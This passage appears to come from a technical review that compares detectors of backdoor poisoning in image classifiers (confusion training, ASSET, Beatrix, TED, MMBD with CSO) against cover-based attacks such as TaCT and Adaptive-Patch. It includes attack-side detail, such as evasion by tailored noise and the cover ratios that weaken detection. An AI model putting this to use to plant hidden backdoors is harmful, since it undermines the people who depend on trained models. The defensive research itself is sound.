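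$$\frac{L(\text{suspect batch}) + (\lambda-1)\,L(\text{confusion batch})}{\lambda},$$

with $\lambda = 20$. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorise them.

If the network can't distinguish clean pictures in the suspect set from those in the confusion batch, the correct label gets only 5% of the training weight and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 10.6%. The best fit assigns probabilities in these proportions, so the network predicts a wrong label. But no picture in the confusion batch carries the trigger, so the network can still learn to associate the trigger with the target class.

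After 6,000 steps, the defender keeps the half of the training pictures with the lowest loss. A new network trains on these and goes through the same confusion. In later rounds the defender keeps a fifth of the original set, then a 25th, a 50th and a 100th, which is 500 pictures on CIFAR-10. If all 150 payload samples remain, they make up 30% of this last subset, compared with 0.3% of the original set. Finally, the method picks out the classes that look like targets and removes the pictures in them whose labels the last network still predicts.

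Covers attach other labels to the trigger, but this should not stop confusion training from exposing the payload samples. To fit a picture of a yield sign with a post-it to the label "yield", a network must recognise yield signs, and confusion training destroys that ability. A network that can detect the trigger but not the kind of sign would give every triggered picture the label most common among them. In Adaptive-Patch, that is easily the target label, because a third of the triggered pictures are payload samples, while the covers are spread over ten classes, with under 7% in each. In TaCT with equal numbers of payload samples and covers, and covers from two classes, the target label is on 50% of the triggered pictures and each cover label is on 25%. The payload samples then match the network's predictions and the covers don't.

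This account is idealised, because a large network can still memorise some covers. It also suggests a harder test, with all the covers taken from a single class and as many covers as payload samples, so that the two labels would be equally common among the triggered samples. Qi and colleagues took their TaCT covers from two classes.

### A retest that changed the ranking

Qi and colleagues compared confusion training with earlier detectors on ResNet-18 networks. The table gives elimination rates on CIFAR-10, then on GTSRB. The last column gives the range of sacrifice rates over these six tests.

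| Detector | TaCT | Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Blend | Sacrifice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 25.3% / 98.7% | 1.1% / 64.7% | 51.6% / 43.4% | 4.4–25.4% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% / 99.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2.8–9.6% |
| SCAn | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.8–2.6% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0% | 77.8% / 0% | 90.2% / 0% | 2.0–5.5% |
| Frequency detector | 100% / 100% | 65.3% / 69.2% | 78.0% / 79.7% | 1.0–34.7% |
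| Confusion training | 100% / 98.5% | 96.0% / 94.2% | 96.2% / 98.3% | 1.5–3.5% |

Confusion training was the only detector that worked against all three attacks on both datasets. After cleaning and retraining, none of the attacks succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. On unpoisoned data, it discarded 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of GTSRB.

On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed most of the payload samples from both Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and attack success after retraining fell to 3.9% and 1.1%, respectively. In the original tests of these attacks, it had removed only 6.9% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples and none of Adaptive-Patch's. The later tests used ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, instead of ResNet-20, which has 270,000, and Qi and colleagues observed much stronger latent separation in the larger network. They also let SPECTRE remove images from the five most suspicious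 classes instead of only one. This change alone could account for much of the improvement, because SPECTRE had probably been searching the wrong class in the earlier tests. Either way, a good part of the adaptive attacks' original success against SPECTRE came from the test set-up.

SCAn's results on TaCT also reversed from the earlier retest, in which it found all the payload samples on CIFAR-10 and missed them on GTSRB. A defender who relies on the separation that ordinary training happens to produce can't know in advance whether detection will work.

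Among the cover-based attacks, confusion training performs worst against Adaptive-Patch. With only 250 clean images, its elimination rate on that attack fell to 84.3%, and it discarded between 16.8% and 21.4% of the clean data across the three cover-based attacks. Networks trained on the remaining data still reached about 92% accuracy. The method was also unstable with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those networks being harder to train. On CIFAR-10, it takes 150 minutes, about twice as long as Spectral Signatures, which takes 77.

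### ASSET: opposite goals for clean and suspect data

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also trains a special network but doesn't rely on wrong labels. The defender has 1,000 clean, unlabelled pictures and trains the network in two opposing steps. The first lowers a loss on the clean pictures, and the second raises it on the suspect training set. Clean pictures in the suspect set resemble those used in the first step, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Only the second step affects the triggered pictures, so they end up with a high loss.

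For the first step, the loss is the variance of the network's class scores,

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\left(f(x)_i - \overline{f(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes, $f(x)_i$ is the score for class $i$ and the bar marks the average over classes. Lowering it makes the scores flat, so that no class stands out. The second step can use the same loss on unlabelled data, or the usual classification loss if there are labels.

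The cancellation fails when there is little poison. With 150 payload samples in 50,000 pictures, fewer than half of all 128-picture batches contain a payload sample, and the clean pictures dominate the second step. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop to find likely poison in each batch. The loop trains a small network to label the clean set 0 and the batch 1, using the outputs of an ordinarily trained, backdoored network. Only the pictures that the small network most confidently labels 1 go into the second step.

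To set the final threshold, ASSET fits a bell curve to the lower half of the training losses and flags every picture whose loss is very unlikely under that curve. This assumes that the attacker altered no more than half the data. Covers count towards that limit if they also get a high loss.

ASSET found between 90.7% and 100% of the payload samples in seven attacks on CIFAR-10, but those attacks didn't include TaCT, Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. WaNet was the closest of the seven to a cover-based attack, because its correctly labelled images with random warps play a similar role to cover samples. ASSET did worst on WaNet, finding 90.7% of the payload samples with a sacrifice rate of 8.09%, compared with at most 0.75% on the other six attacks.

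ASSET's false alarms on WaNet may be randomly warped pictures. Pan and colleagues followed the attacks' original settings, and Nguyen and Tran randomly warped 20% of their pictures, which would be 10,000 here. ASSET wrongly flagged about 3,600 pictures in total. If nearly all of those were randomly warped, it flagged about a third of the randomly warped pictures. Pan and colleagues don't break down the false alarms, and another possible explanation is that the slight warps are hard to tell from clean pictures.

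There is a theoretical reason to expect ASSET to flag covers. Pan and colleagues justify their search with a classic result, Le Cam's bound, on the smallest average error any detector can reach when it must tell two distributions apart:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right).$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Payload and cover pictures both carry the trigger, which doesn't occur in clean data, so the TV between either kind and clean pictures is 1 and a perfect detector exists. In the adaptive attacks, the attacker draws the label after choosing the picture, so payload and cover pictures come from the same distribution. The TV between them is 0, and a detector that ignores labels can't tell them apart better than chance. The unlabelled version of ASSET should therefore flag both kinds at about the same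 rate, though the labelled version could treat them differently.

Pan and colleagues' comparison is also an independent test of confusion training. Confusion training found 95.8% of WaNet's payload samples and at least 95% in five other attacks, but none in Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles features of the target class. It also did badly with large amounts of poison, missing 3,659 of 10,000 payload samples with a blended trigger and all of them when half the dataset was poisoned. ASSET missed 13 and 8 respectively. But an attacker who knew the whole defence, including the clean set, cut ASSET's elimination rate on an ordinary patch attack from 99.5% to 60.6% by adding tailored noise to the payload samples.

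### Looking inside the earlier layers

Most detectors that use representations look at the layer just before the classification and ask whether a picture is far from the rest of its class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* introduced a detector, Beatrix, that looks at how features occur together. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) treats one layer's output as a matrix $v$ with a row for each channel (a learned feature) and a column for each position in the picture. It then computes

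$$G = vv^T,$$

known as the Gram matrix. Each entry of $G$ measures how strongly two channels respond at the same positions.

Suppose a picture has two positions, and channels A and B each respond with strength 3 at one of them. Their entry in $G$ is 9 if they respond at the same position and 0 if they respond at different ones. The average response of each channel is 1.5 in both cases, so a detector that used only averages would miss the difference. Beatrix also raises the responses to higher powers before multiplying, which gives more weight to strong ones. It then checks whether the result is an outlier compared with the results for pictures of the class the network predicts.

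Covers needn't remove every trace of the trigger inside the network, so Beatrix could still detect triggered pictures that no longer form a cluster. In Pan and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 clean pictures, it found 82.2% of WaNet's payload samples and wrongly flagged 0.53% of the clean ones. Its detection rate on other attacks ranged from 12.0% to 93.8%. Its clearest failure against covers was in Alam and colleagues' ReVeil tests, where it narrowly missed the suppressed backdoor.

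Topological evolution dynamics (TED) compares an input with clean samples at several layers of the network and tracks how its position relative to them changes. TED appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, according to *TED-LaST* (2025), which extends it to adaptive attacks. The defender needs full access to the network and, according to *TED++* (2025), a later variant, at least two clean samples per class. TED checks incoming images, so it doesn't need the training set.

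Suppose a source-restricted attack makes a network classify stop signs with a post-it as speed-limit signs. Because the backdoor should work only on stop signs, the network has to represent the input as a stop sign somewhere before classifying it as a speed limit. A real speed-limit sign need not follow that path. Covers force the network to check the source class, so they might make the path more distinctive for this approach, even though they hide the payload samples in the last layer.

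### Testing a finished network

A buyer who receives only the trained network can't use confusion training or ASSET. For this situation, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* adds a term to existing detectors. One such detector, MMBD, searches for any input that gives a class the largest lead over all the others. A backdoored target class tends to allow an unusually large lead, but some classes have such distinctive features that they allow one without a backdoor.

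Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) penalises inputs that resemble the class's own clean pictures. In a linear example with three features, "yield" has weights $(5, 0, 0)$ and "speed limit" has $(0, 3, 2)$, where the 2 is the effect of the post-it. Over inputs of length 1, the highest possible scores are 5 for "yield" and $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6$ for "speed limit", so "yield" looks more suspicious. Excluding the features that belong to the real signs, the first for "yield" and the second for "speed limit", changes the scores to 0 and 2, and the backdoor stands out. In a real network, CSO estimates each class's own features from about ten clean pictures per class.

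Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested it on what they describe as a new "mixed-label" attack. The attack follows the labelling rule Tang and colleagues had used for TaCT, with covers from every class except the source and target, and as many covers as payload samples. Each cell in the table gives the result without covers and then with them, for attacks on CIFAR-10 with one source class. The detectors' figures are the share of trials in which the detector found the backdoor and identified the right target class.

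| | Patch | Chessboard pattern | Single pixel | Blended patch | False alarms on clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False trigger rate | 54.3% → 24.6% | 58.4% → 24.4% | 36.4% → 4.3% | 41.8% → 6.5% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 94% → 48% | 70% → 42% | 78% → 10% | 60% → 48% | 28% |
| PT-RED | 10% → 12% | 100% → 90% | 100% → 84% | 90% → 78% | 38% |
| MMBD | 66% → 40% | 32% → 0% | 68% → 20% | 52% → 12% | 14% |
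| MMBD with CSO | 96% → 70% | 78% → 66% | 100% → 94% | 84% → 78% | 4% |

Covers hurt Neural Cleanse most on the single-pixel trigger, where they left almost no leakage for it to use. They had little effect on PT-RED, which checks each pair of source and target classes separately and so doesn't need the trigger to work on other classes. PT-RED failed to detect the patch with or without covers, probably because it searches for a pattern added to the pixels and a patch replaces them. It also raised false alarms on more than a third of the clean networks.

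MMBD with CSO had the best overall record. Attacks with seven source classes were harder to detect. On GTSRB, covers lowered the method's detection rate for the patch from 92% to 58%, with false alarms on 14% of clean networks. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, covers lowered the rate for the patch from 78% to 20%, the lowest result for a cover-based attack. Covers may have hurt the method because the trigger needs source-class features to work well, and those features also raise the source class's score, which reduces the target class's lead.

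Yang, Miller and Kesidis also varied the number of covers for the patch attack, with 50 payload samples:

| Covers | Cover ratio | Attack success | False trigger rate | Detected by MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.2% | 54.3% | 96% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 93.6% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 50 | 1 | 92.1% | 24.6% | 70% |
| 100 | 2 | 87.1% | 12.5% | 62% |
| 150 | 3 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 46% |

Each detection rate comes from five runs on each of ten networks, so a single network can change it by ten points. The overall fall is too large to be chance, but the differences between neighbouring rows could be. Attack success fell by only about three points at a cover ratio of 3, whereas Adaptive-Blend, whose covers and payload samples come from the same classes, lost more than 30 points at the same ratio. A source-restricted attack can therefore use cover ratios well beyond the range that Tang and colleagues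 tested with little loss of attack success.

Against Adaptive-Blend, MMBD with CSO detected the backdoor in 98% of trials. An attack meant to work on every class needs a network that responds strongly to the full trigger, and MMBD can find an input that produces that response even if the training pictures carried only a faint version of the trigger. The paper includes no matching attack without covers, so the result doesn't show how much the covers reduced detection. CSO also detected a second attack, Adaptive-Blend-2, in at least 90% of trials. This attack uses pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog" and, despite its name, includes no covers in the paper's description.

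### Do covers give themselves away?

Adaptive-Blend probably has too few covers in any one class for a detector that examines classes separately to find them. But a defender who ignored the labels and searched the whole dataset for a repeated pattern would have 300 triggered examples to find instead of 150.

Qi and colleagues don't report how many covers each detector flagged, but their results for the frequency detector allow an estimate. This detector, published by Zeng and colleagues in 2021, looks for artefacts in the frequencies of a picture. It uses neither the label nor a backdoored network. On clean CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the pictures, and on the seven attacks without covers it flagged 0.7% or 0.8%. The rate was higher only for the four attacks with covers. If Qi and colleagues counted covers as clean, the extra false alarms should be covers:

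| Attack | Covers | Sacrifice rate | Implied share of covers flagged | Share of payload samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 150 | 1.1% | about 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 300 | 1.2% | about 67% | 65.3% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 150 | 1.0% | about 67% | 78.0% |
| WaNet | 5,000 | 10.8% | about 96% | 6.1% |

The first three estimates are rough, because rounding in the published rates could shift them by a third or more. Qi and colleagues' list of settings gives 150 covers for Adaptive-Patch and 300 for Adaptive-Blend, the reverse of the counts in the original attacks. The original counts are more plausible, since 150 covers would put the share for Adaptive-Patch above 100%. The WaNet estimate is much more reliable, and the same calculation on GTSRB gives about 94%.

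So covers can be easy to find, and in WaNet they were far easier to find than the payload samples, presumably because random warps leave rougher traces than the smooth warp used as the trigger. On the same data, confusion training instead removed 96.5% of the payload samples but at most 3% of the 5,000 covers, since its sacrifice rate was 0.3%, or about 140 pictures.

The labels of pictures that share a pattern are better evidence of an attack than the pattern's presence in many classes, which watermarks and photo borders can also cause. In Adaptive-Blend, just over half the triggered pictures have the target label, whereas a harmless pattern spread evenly over ten classes would have 10% in each. Even with nine covers for every payload sample, the target label's share would be about 19%. A defender who could collect the triggered pictures could therefore identify the target class by counting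 labels, and covers would only reduce the imbalance.

Deleting every triggered sample a detector finds is risky if the search is incomplete. The frequency detector removed 65.3% of Adaptive-Patch's payload samples and apparently a similar share of its covers, which left their ratio about the same. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time. SPECTRE removed only somewhat more of the payload samples, 77.8%, but attack success fell to 1.1%. It searched only half the classes, so at least half the covers should have remained, more than four for each of the roughly 33 payload samples it missed. A defender who finds triggered samples would probably do better to delete only those with the suspected target label, because the remaining covers train the network to ignore the trigger.
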